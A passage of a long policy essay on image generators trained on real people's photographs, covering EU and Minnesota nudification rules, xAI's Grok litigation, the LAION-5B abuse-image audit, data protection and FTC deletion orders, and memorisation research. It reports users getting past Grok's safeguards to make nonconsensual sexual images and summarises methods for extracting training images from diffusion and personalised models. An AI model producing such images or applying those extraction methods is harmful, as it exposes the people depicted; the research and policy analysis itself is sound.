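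Over-filtering is the bigger worry. The AI Act's fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the Act has no matching penalty for refusing a lawful picture. Consent is also hard to check online. For most providers the cheapest way to comply will be to refuse all realistic nudity, including pictures that adults request of themselves.

### What a rule about sexual images leaves out

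A universal ban on sexual images doesn't stop a model from reproducing people's other photographs. The EU's ban, for example, would not cover a near copy of a passport, a school portrait or the CommonPool photograph of an unconscious child.

A defender of equal protection can answer by adding another universal rule, that a model must not output a near copy of anyone's photograph without permission. This is a good answer, but although the rule covers everyone, it helps only the people in the training data, because a model can't copy a picture it never trained on. To enforce the rule, a developer would have to compare outputs with the training images. The defender can still hold that everyone is owed the same protection, but not that developers can ignore whom they trained on.

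Equal rules can also leave people with unequal risks. The EU asks providers to make forbidden images sufficiently unlikely, which allows for some failures. If a model has already learned a person's likeness, a user may need only her name to produce a forbidden image of her, whereas for most people the user would have to supply photographs. How much this matters depends on how much of a person's likeness the model retains.

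The bigger omission is that a rule about outputs doesn't cover training. Under such a rule, a company could train on thousands of leaked intimate pictures without doing anything wrong, provided its model never produced a sexual image of a real person. The women in those pictures would still have a complaint, as the children pictured in NudeNet do.

In Recital 16, the EU's legislators left people whatever remedies national law gives them for violations of their image, privacy and dignity. Someone who believes in equal protection can therefore accept that training on a person's pictures may wrong her and still hold that deletion, compensation and data protection law are the right responses, and that the model itself should treat everyone the same. This view is probably correct for a scraped holiday photograph but less convincing for a record of abuse, since even a clothed portrait based on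 one could distress the survivor.

### Putting the responsibility on users

Supporters of user responsibility would ask much less of the developer. On 14 January 2026, as the outcry over Grok grew, Elon Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. CyberScoop reports that he also implied that users, rather than the technology, were mainly responsible for its output. He added that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal".

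xAI has since taken that position to court. By July it had begun suing users whom it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent. In late August, according to the Irish Examiner, it sued two men who face criminal charges over such images of minors. It wants them to pay the costs of the lawsuits that their victims have brought against xAI. Those claims appear to be unresolved.

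This view has some merit. A man who uploads a photograph of his stepdaughter to an image editor and asks for abuse images has made every choice that matters morally. A camera maker isn't to blame for what a voyeur does with the camera, and most people who use an image editor never ask for anything of the kind. If the user bears all the blame, it makes no difference whether the model was trained on the victim's pictures, other people's, or none.

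### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

The largest legal dispute over this view concerns a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting people use tools that "nudify". The law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image of an identifiable individual to show an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to that individual. Like the EU's ban, the law applies regardless of a tool's training history. Victims can sue, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

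xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. His September decision left the First Amendment question open, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, points out.

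xAI appealed, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and contained no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays from a local CBS station. So Minnesota can't enforce its law for now, and neither court has explained whether it thinks the law is constitutional.

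### The free-expression case

xAI accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nude images of others without consent. Its objection is that the law punishes companies for helping to create a lot of lawful speech as well. The complaint includes satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk himself in scant clothing, as MPR News (2026) reports, and xAI argues that the law also catches "humorous, scientific, artistic, satirical or innocuous images". According to Fortune (2026), xAI adds that the law has no safe harbour for companies, covers images whose subjects consented, and defines intimate parts so broadly that it takes in body parts people routinely show in public. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, told MPR News (2026) that the company has strong arguments, partly because the law does not ask what anyone intended.

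Minnesota's lawyers reply that supplying a tool is conduct, so xAI's own speech isn't at stake. They also say xAI can't argue on its users' behalf, because it claims to forbid them to nudify real people and has sued some who did. This second argument settles little, because satirists and consenting adults still lose something under a broad ban, whoever is entitled to challenge it in court.

Satire deserves the most care. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, which no reasonable reader could have taken as fact. Minnesota's law applies only to realistic images, so it wouldn't cover most drawn caricatures. But a photographic-looking picture of a naked president riding a missile could show a convincing body and still be an obvious joke. The EU's ban would cover that picture too, since an absurd setting doesn't exempt it. This would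 restrict satirists a little, though they have mocked rulers for centuries without photographic nudes.

Journalists have less to lose. A newspaper illustrating a former prisoner's account of a strip search could use a drawing, an invented face or a picture the former prisoner had approved. A realistic fake nude of a real person could mislead readers. A reporter investigating whether an app undresses people can test it with a photograph of a colleague who agrees.

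Consenting adults have the strongest complaint, mainly about how Minnesota drafted its law. Its definition of nudifying does not mention consent, so it appears to cover a performer who wants to generate nude pictures of herself. The EU's ban does not apply to her. EU legislators considered the ban a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from general-purpose providers. American courts may demand more. Still, concern for free expression is a good reason to write such laws narrowly, but a poor reason to leave everything to users.

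### Where user responsibility falls short

Blaming the user doesn't clear the developer, because both can be responsible for the same harm. The camera comparison also fails for a hosted model. A camera maker never learns what its customers photograph, while xAI receives each request, makes the picture on computers it controls and delivers the result. When Musk promised that Grok would refuse illegal requests, he conceded that his company has some control over what Grok makes. According to Ticong, xAI changed Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect.

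The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose makers generally can't see what users ask for but do choose what to release. Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and some users protested. Michigan Public cites researchers who found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of explicit content. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI dropped its restrictions to win users back, which the company disputes.

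Suing users also requires finding them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. Often only the company has records that could identify the person. Jane Doe 4 alleges that xAI sent the authorities a single report about her stepfather, which left out the generated images and his IP address, and that it didn't respond when investigators asked for the address, which can help trace an internet connection. If that is true, xAI withheld information needed to hold him responsible.

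Above all, users don't choose the training data. Even if they deserved all the blame for their requests, none of them decided to train a model on a stranger's leaked pictures or a record of her abuse. A subject can also be harmed when the user means no harm. If the model answers an innocent request with a near copy of a real woman's photograph, the user has done nothing wrong, but the picture has been exposed again. The developer chose to train on it, and in a case like this nobody else can be held responsible for what the model returned.

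## The view that the data and the model must be dealt with, not the behaviour

David Thiel's audit of LAION-5B came with advice about models already trained on the dataset. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the advice was that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". To deprecate software is to declare it obsolete and tell people to stop using it. The wording Hendrix put to Thiel in their interview was narrower, covering only models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 "that have not had safety measures applied".

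Under the broad version of this view, a model should be withdrawn because of what its developers trained it on, while the narrow version lets it stay if somebody corrects its behaviour. Thiel's own reasons were mostly about behaviour. He told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models and not the datasets, and he called version 1.5 "a toxic base-level model" largely because of what people were producing with it. Anyone who wants a well-behaved model withdrawn too would also have to argue that running a model built on stolen images is still a way of using those images.

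### A well-behaved model as a continuing use

Surgeons have faced a similar question about an atlas of the human body produced by Eduard Pernkopf, a Viennese anatomist and committed Nazi. Its artists probably drew some of the illustrations from the bodies of people the regime had executed. The drawings are unusually accurate, and surgeons have used them to find nerves and spare patients pain. Critics object that however much good the atlas does, anyone who uses it is using people who never agreed to be in it. Its publisher stopped printing it in the 1990s. In 2017 Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, concluded that surgeons may consult the atlas to help a patient, as long as they are open about where it came from.

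The owner of a model trained on leaked intimate pictures would be offering the public something made partly from those pictures, even if the model never produced an indecent image. Refusing sexual requests would change what customers receive but not what the product was made from. On this view, to stop using the pictures the owner must delete them and then either retrain the model without them or withdraw it.

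The comparison is weaker than it looks. The atlas shows the victims' bodies, and surgeons want those particular drawings. Most training pictures are not visible in a model, and the model would work just as well without any one of them. If a model retains nothing of a photograph, the model's owner can fairly say that the use has ended. But Polak excused the atlas because it helps patients and its users acknowledge its history. Few image generators serve such an urgent purpose, and few developers disclose what they trained on.

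### A cleaned dataset and unchanged models

LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023, but cleaning it was awkward. Thiel told Hendrix that the dataset was stored with a public record of every change. If LAION had just deleted a few thousand links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images.

LAION deleted far more entries than it needed to, so that the illegal ones would be hidden among them. On 30 August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-caption pairs, in two versions. For the first, it removed about 65 million entries. These were links that matched child-protection organisations' lists, and entries that software rated as almost certainly explicit and whose captions also triggered a keyword filter. For the stricter version it removed about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. Neither removal specifically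 targeted intimate pictures that adults never agreed to share, though the stricter one probably caught many of them.

LAION urged laboratories that still held the old dataset to switch to the new one or use it to clean their copies. This did not change models already trained on the old data. In December 2023, Thiel knew of no model withdrawn because of his findings. When the clean dataset appeared, he praised LAION's work but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

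Runway had taken down Stable Diffusion 1.5 the day before. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently asked the company why the model was still publicly available. Runway called the withdrawal a "planned deprecation" of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

It came late, and copies of version 1.5 that other people had uploaded were still available in August 2026. In November 2024, a case study by the child-safety organisation Thorn described the model as widely used to make abuse images and as a uniquely high risk (Partnership on AI, 2024). Thorn blames both the abuse images in the training data and the mix of adult sexual pictures with innocent pictures of children, so deleting every illegal image would have removed only part of the danger.

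It is unclear whether such a model is itself illegal, though data protection law has gone further than criminal law on the question. Thiel said nobody was sure how criminal law applied even to the dataset, because lawmakers wrote possession laws with something more deliberate in mind than a thousand images among almost six billion.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) comes closest to a legal answer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), issued it at the request of Ireland's authority. That authority had asked, among other things, what happens to an AI model if its developer broke the law by training on people's data.

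The answer depends on whether the model is anonymous. The Board says personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get information from it about those in the training data, whether deliberately or through ordinary use. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else could reasonably be expected to try. The developer must supply evidence that the model is anonymous.

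Suppose a company called Pictor scrapes an intimate photograph of a woman called Ana, which a former partner posted with her name, and trains an image model on it. European law requires a legal basis for using personal data. Developers who lack consent often rely on "legitimate interests", for which they must show that their purpose is lawful, that they need the data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Suppose Pictor fails this test, so its training was unlawful. The European Data Protection Board sets out three scenarios for such cases.

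In the first case, the model retains information about Ana, and Pictor itself offers the model to the public. If a regulator orders Pictor to delete her data, Pictor can't keep using it in the running model. Without such an order, the regulator has to judge from the facts how far the unlawful training affects the later service. If Pictor again relies on legitimate interests, the earlier breach counts against it, since Ana would hardly expect a company to keep using a picture it had no right to.

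In the second, Pictor supplies the same model to another firm, which puts it into a photo app. That firm has to show that it checked the model's origins, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. The greater the risk to people like Ana, the more thorough its checks should be. If a regulator had publicly ruled against Pictor, the firm could not claim it didn't know. But it would count in the firm's favour if Pictor had built in filters that the firm could not bypass.

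In the third case, Pictor makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If Pictor can prove this, running the model no longer involves personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to its operation and the unlawful training should not affect it. A regulator can still act against Pictor over the training.

The third scenario conflicts with the idea that any model built on stolen pictures is a continuing use of them. In the Board's view, Ana has a claim over the running model only as long as someone could extract personal data from it. That seems right for a holiday photograph but less satisfying for an intimate one, because Pictor could take the picture unlawfully, profit from the model and keep it, provided that its engineers made the personal data impossible to extract. Deterrence would then depend on a fine for the original training.

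The test also leads to an odd result. A model that had memorised someone else's photograph would probably fail the test even if it retained nothing of Ana's. The GDPR would then cover the model Pictor was running, but Ana might have nothing in it to erase.

### Erasing a picture, a dataset or a model

The Board says a regulator that finds a breach can fine the company, temporarily limit the use of the data, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any measure has to be proportionate. The regulator may consider the risk to the people concerned, how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could correct the problem by retraining the model.

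Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, entitles Ana to have her personal data deleted if a company used it unlawfully, and she doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. A regulator can also order the deletion even if she never asks. The exceptions include some for free expression and scientific research, but the company behind a commercial image generator would struggle to rely on them for a leaked intimate photograph.

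Pictor can delete the picture file in seconds, but what it must do about the parameters is much less clear. Federica Velli notes in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* (2025) that erasure may be technically complex for a model that has learned from the data. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum adds that Europe's legislators did not write Article 17 for machine learning. The EDPB mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", which allows for either. It also suggests letting people report that a model has memorised them, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and test a remedy.

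In its 2025 recommendations, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects developers to consider retraining a model that contains personal data in response to a request, unless that would be disproportionate. It accepts output filters as a fallback, so a request to change the model can lead to a change in its behaviour instead.

### American orders to delete models

American regulators have already made companies delete models, though smaller ones. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did so in 2019. It ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data the consultancy had illegally collected from Facebook users.

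The first well-known case about photographs came in January 2021 and involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, when in most places it was on by default and users couldn't turn it off. It also alleged that the company kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

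The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required three deletions:

- within 30 days, the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all "face embeddings", numerical descriptions of faces, from users who had not expressly consented to them;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with images of users' faces or other biometric information from the app.

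Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. In earlier cases the FTC had let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to improperly obtained data. Chopra's point is hard to dispute in this case, because if Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept the face recognition system and lost only data it no longer needed.

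Later cases involved more sensitive pictures and more companies. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, a maker of home security cameras, of training algorithms on customers' private videos without their consent. It also alleged that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, some from cameras in bathrooms and bedrooms. The FTC's proposed order required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed and to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The same year, the FTC proposed an order requiring Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

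Deleting the data and the model can take years. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave almost three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC settled the case in 2026, but the settlement bound only OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that in April, twelve years after receiving the photographs, Clarifai nevertheless told the FTC it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress it had deleted the models it had trained on them. Nobody outside the company seems to know how long it used the models or whether anything derived from them survives elsewhere.

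None of these orders applied to a large image generator, and it is not clear that any other order has. They mostly concern systems that recognise faces or analyse video, where one company controlled the model and had data it should not have had from a known group of users. An image generator trained on five billion scraped pictures has no clear list of victims, and if its parameters are public, no single owner can delete it.

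### What deletion is supposed to achieve

Lawyers often call these orders "algorithmic disgorgement", though Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, reports that the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend rejects the term. Disgorgement normally means giving up a profit, but deleting a model destroys something valuable without paying the people in the photographs. Unjust benefit is therefore a poor argument for deletion.

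In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Wilf-Townsend offers better reasons for deletion, arguing that it deters companies from misusing data and helps manage ongoing harm. A developer who expects to keep the model will treat a fine as a business expense, but one who could lose the model will find it much cheaper to check the data first.

Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* separates orders that respond to a wrong in making a model from orders that respond to harm in using it. Lee thinks deletion is often inappropriate, but her distinction is useful here. An owner who reliably stops people from making fake nudes with a model has dealt with the complaint about its use, but better filters don't address the complaint that the owner trained it on Ana's picture.

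### Cost and lost uses

Critics of this view usually start with the cost of retraining. *Machine Unlearning*, a lawyers' note from JD Supra, calls retraining the cleanest way to make a generative model forget data, but prohibitively expensive and nearly impossible for large language models. Image models can be much cheaper to train. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, put the computing cost of the original Stable Diffusion at about $600,000 in 2022. That is too much to spend every time someone objects to a holiday photograph, but it is not an excessive price for removing records of child abuse from a product that millions of people use.

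A developer can also spread the cost by collecting requests and leaving all of those pictures out of the next version, which it was going to train anyway. Ana would have to put up with the old version until then. The EDPB suggests pausing between collecting pictures and training on them so that people can opt out without giving a reason, which would cost even less. But few people know their pictures are in a dataset, and a woman whose former partner posted a photograph of her may not even know that it is online.

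Withdrawing a model also takes it away from people who did nothing wrong. Many users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its offshoots were presumably making book covers or pictures of dragons. Researchers would lose access too, and Thiel himself wanted some people to go on studying version 1.5 to learn how the abuse images had affected it.

These losses are real but mostly temporary. Someone who draws dragons can switch to another model, with some annoyance, and a few supervised research groups could keep copies for study. Withdrawing a model with no good substitute, such as one that hospitals relied on, would be harder to justify. A general image generator in 2026 has plenty of competitors, so the objection supports giving users notice but not keeping the model available permanently.

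### Copies that nobody can recall

A regulator can't send a sworn-statement form to everyone who still holds a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it can't identify them. An order like the one against Rite Aid, which required the company to pass the instruction on to third parties, works only if the company knows who those parties are.

Withdrawing a model still makes it harder to find, discourages businesses from building on it and stops the original publisher from offering new downloads. The audit's phrase "where feasible" already allowed for the limits of withdrawal. The copies already downloaded are a reason to check the data before release, when the publisher still controls everything. They are not a reason to deal with behaviour instead, because once the parameters are public the publisher can't add a filter to those copies either.

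### A few images among billions

The most serious difficulty with deleting models is proportionality. Everalbum's system learned from faces its users supplied, whereas the abuse images that the audit confirmed were a tiny share of LAION-5B. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in several important situations, including the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. If a regulator copied the words "in whole or in part" from the Everalbum order, a single improper photograph in the training data could require the deletion of any large model, and probably every developer has at least one such photograph.

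A rule based on the share of bad images would favour the developers who scrape the most. A developer with a thousand abuse images could make their share look negligible by adding a billion holiday photos, which would do nothing for the children in the abuse images.

European law contains a stricter rule. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole collection, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. The GDPR counts information about someone's sex life as sensitive, so Ana's photograph may well qualify. Taken literally, the ruling could make an indiscriminate crawl of the web unlawful because of one such picture. The EDPB cites the ruling but leaves sensitive data out of its analysis, and it is hard to imagine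 a regulator ordering the deletion of a major model on that ground alone.

How avoidable the wrong was seems a better guide to the remedy than the number of images. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) quotes a LAION engineer's earlier admission that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". A developer that trains on records of abuse without running the standard checks, or continues after learning they are there, should have to retrain or withdraw the model, however small a share of the data they make up. A developer that checked carefully but missed a picture should delete it and train the next version without it. That is also enough for almost all ordinary scraped photographs.

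### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement between the three views is about what people deserve, but much of it depends on five questions of fact. The first is how much a model retains of a person in its training data. If it retains nothing, specific protection has little to protect, and a regulator may treat the model as anonymous. The second is whether engineers can remove one person's influence from a model. If they can, Ana could get most of what she wants without anyone deleting the whole model. The third is whether a system has to recognise a person to protect her by refusing requests. If it does, it may need to keep a record of her face or name that she might not want. The fourth is whether an outsider can check that a developer has removed someone's influence. If not, Ana has only the company's word, as OkCupid's users have only Clarifai's. The fifth is whether clean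 data protects the public better than changes in behaviour do. People who want clean data assume that it does, but CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports experiments that cast doubt on this.

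## How much of a depicted person a model retains

A model can produce a picture of a particular woman in three ways. It can return a near copy of a training image of her. It can make a new picture when a user types her name, if it has learned what she looks like. Or it can work from photographs that the user supplies, even if she was not in the training data.

Most of the measurements come from versions of Stable Diffusion, because outsiders can examine both the model and the pictures it trained on.

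### Near copies of training images

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, ran the test that later researchers usually start from. They counted a training image as memorised if they could get the model to output a picture very close to it without giving the model the image itself. They measured closeness point by point:

distance = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

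Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two pictures at the same point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of values compared. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the team counted pictures up to 0.15 apart as copies. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original.

This definition is deliberately narrow. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognizable picture of him, but they didn't count it because it wasn't close to any single training photograph.

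"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes a search for copies of training images in a model's output. The researchers chose the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates in the data, where they most expected to find copying. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, or 175 million in total. A model normally produces a different picture each time, so if at least ten of the 500 were almost the same, the researchers suspected a copy and compared it with the training data. They found 94 images that met the paper's definition of a copy, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions tried. In 58 per cent of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person.

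Imagen, a Google model that was not public, reproduced training images at a higher rate. The team tried the 1,000 most duplicated captions in its training data and got copies of 23 images. This rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because Imagen's shorter list held only the most extreme cases. But Imagen also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. The same search on Stable Diffusion, with 10,000 unusual pictures, found no copies.

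Repetition in the training data clearly mattered. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates there, though the search started from duplicated images and so would mostly find those. When the team removed duplicates from a small dataset and retrained a small model on it, the number of copied images fell only from 1,280 to 986.

How often a model copies a picture also depends on the other pictures in the dataset. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tiny labelled pictures and held constant how often each target picture occurred. The models copied 80.7 per cent of the targets at least once when the rest of a target's category consisted of 25 pictures, each repeated sixteen times, but only 18.0 per cent when it consisted of 400 different pictures. If large models behave the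 same way, a portrait among millions of other portraits is fairly safe from being copied, more so than a photograph of something rarely photographed. The three unusual pictures from Imagen fit that explanation.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which captions affected copying about as much as duplication did, and models that don't use text copied far less often.

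### Copying in newer models

One cause of copying is the way Stable Diffusion processes requests. Version 1.4 converts each request into a fixed number of units and fills the empty places by repeating the end-of-text marker. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that these repeated markers influence a copied picture much more than the user's words do. Version 2.1 fills the empty places differently, and exact copying largely disappears. The developers had changed the text encoder mainly to improve performance, so the privacy gain was unintended.

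Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as a copy. Earlier studies usually counted any picture above a set similarity score, without working out how often an unrelated picture would pass by chance. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) compared 61 images from a benchmark of known copies with control images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorised. They certified 36 of the 61 as copies while keeping the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent. With a measure suited to occasional copying, they certified 46. The remaining images may still be copies that the test was too weak to confirm.

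Some newer designs leak more of their training images. An autoregressive image model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training images in 5,000 attempts from the largest such model they tested. They recovered only five from a hybrid of the newer and older designs. These were research models trained on ImageNet. The researchers gave the model part of each picture, so the result shows how much it had stored, not what an ordinary user would come across.

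A model may also reproduce only one region of a training image, or its general template, and change the rest, according to earlier findings described in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A measure that averages the difference between two images over the whole picture could miss a copied face on a new background, and the face may be what matters to the person depicted.

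Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the image generators that most people use in 2026. Kim and No write that no one had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two newer families of models. As late as October 2026, Joo and colleagues ran their main tests on captions known to cause copying in older models, 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0. This is surely partly because researchers need the training images to recognise a copy, and companies seldom disclose them. The hundred or so copies from 2023 therefore prove that this kind of leak happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in current products.

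### A likeness from a name

Obama's picture didn't count as a copy, but a model that has connected his name with his face can still produce a fake photograph of him for a stranger. The imitation threshold is the number of training images of a person above which a model can produce a recognisable likeness of them.

The direct way to find the threshold would be to train a model many times over, with a different number of pictures of the same person each time. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated that this could cost $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures. They compared different people within a finished model instead:

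1. They drew up four lists of 400 entries each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.
2. They counted each person's pictures in the training data by searching the captions for the name, then used face recognition to discard pictures of somebody else. On average, only about 60 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or style really showed it.
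3. They had the model generate 1,000 pictures from requests containing each name, and software scored how closely the faces matched the person's training photographs.
4. They sorted the people by number of pictures and used a standard statistical method to find where the scores first jumped.

For art styles they did the same with software that compares paintings. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the jumps came at these numbers of images:

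| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues give the range as 200 to 600 images overall and 234 to 527 for faces alone. They also asked 15 people to judge generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and the threshold matched those judgments 82.5 per cent of the time.

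The shortcut depends on three assumptions. The first is that people on the same list are interchangeable, so that the model would have reproduced an actor with 50 pictures as well as one with 500 if both had had 500. The second is that the number of pictures doesn't vary with anything else that affects the likeness. This is doubtful, because famous people probably also have clearer portraits and more accurate captions. The third is that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns, and the paper's own results count against this. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model did not learn her face. Politicians with few pictures were alone in them about twice as often as celebrities were, which may be why their threshold is lower.

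Counting by name can also undercount a person's pictures. Only 172 pictures were captioned "Thandiwe Newton", but the model produced a recognisable likeness of her because another 12,177 were captioned "Thandie Newton".

The paper's conclusion that models cannot imitate anyone with fewer than 200 training images is too strong. The threshold is where the scores for a group jump, so a model could still imitate a particular person who falls below it. The lists also included only well-known people. A private person with 150 clear portraits, all captioned with an unusual name, might well be easier to imitate than Cobb.

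At least one study has run this kind of test on newer models. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) prompted two versions each of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 with the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia. They had no counts of training images, so they used visits to each person's Wikipedia page as a measure of fame. The images of more famous people looked more like them, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. For the least famous tenth, the models generated faces based on the name alone, and these were about as generic as the faces for made-up names with similar spelling.

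FLUX.1 produced fewer recognisable people than Stable Diffusion XL. Some users have guessed that its developers rewrote the training captions or removed personal names from them, but nobody has confirmed this. If the guess is right, developers can greatly weaken the link a model learns between names and faces without deleting any photographs.

For these results, Alper and colleagues scored likeness with face recognition software, then checked the scores against human judgments. The two agreed much better for white faces (a correlation of 0.74) than for Black faces (0.44) or Asian faces (0.36). Auditors who relied on such software could tell some people that a model doesn't reproduce their likeness when their friends would recognise it at once.

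### A likeness from supplied photographs

Personalisation means training a model further on a few photographs of one person so that it can depict them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that a handful of ordinary photographs is enough, and that none of them has to have been in the original training data. This is far fewer than the imitation threshold because the model already has general information about faces, and the extra training is devoted to one person instead of billions of pictures.

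An image editor can work from a single picture with no further training, as Jane Doe 4 alleges Grok did with her family photograph.

Even if a developer deleted every picture of a particular woman from the training data and retrained the model, the new model would still accept a picture of her from a user.

Personalisation adds a new set of training images, which can also leak. Many people share their personalised models online. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) recovered about 20 per cent of the images used to personalise such models in most of their tests. They worked largely with paintings and objects, but they also succeeded with models that strangers had posted. If a woman's former partner personalises a model with her private photographs and posts it online, other people could therefore recover some of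 those photographs.

In that case she is a training subject even though the original developer never used her pictures. The arguments for specific protection apply to the man who trained on her pictures, and perhaps to the website that hosts the result. They give her no special claim against the original developer, although it may have general duties to prevent misuse.

### Three people in the same dataset

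Suppose a company trains an image model on a web scrape that includes pictures of three women.

Nora appears in four photographs from a running club's website, captioned with her name. That is far below any threshold Verma and colleagues found, so a model asked for her by name will most likely produce an invented face, or a celebrity's face if she shares the celebrity's name. The model is also unlikely to produce a near copy of one of the photographs unless that photograph is unusual or appears on hundreds of the club's web pages. But the four photographs could be enough for somebody to personalise a model to depict her. That risk comes from the photographs being public, so it would be the same if the scrape had missed them.

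The view that training history should make no difference is close to right for Nora. A refusal that applied to her because she was in the data would guard against something the model probably can't do, and wouldn't protect her from what users can do with any photograph of her. She needs the same rule against sexual images as everyone else, and she can still ask the company to delete the four pictures.

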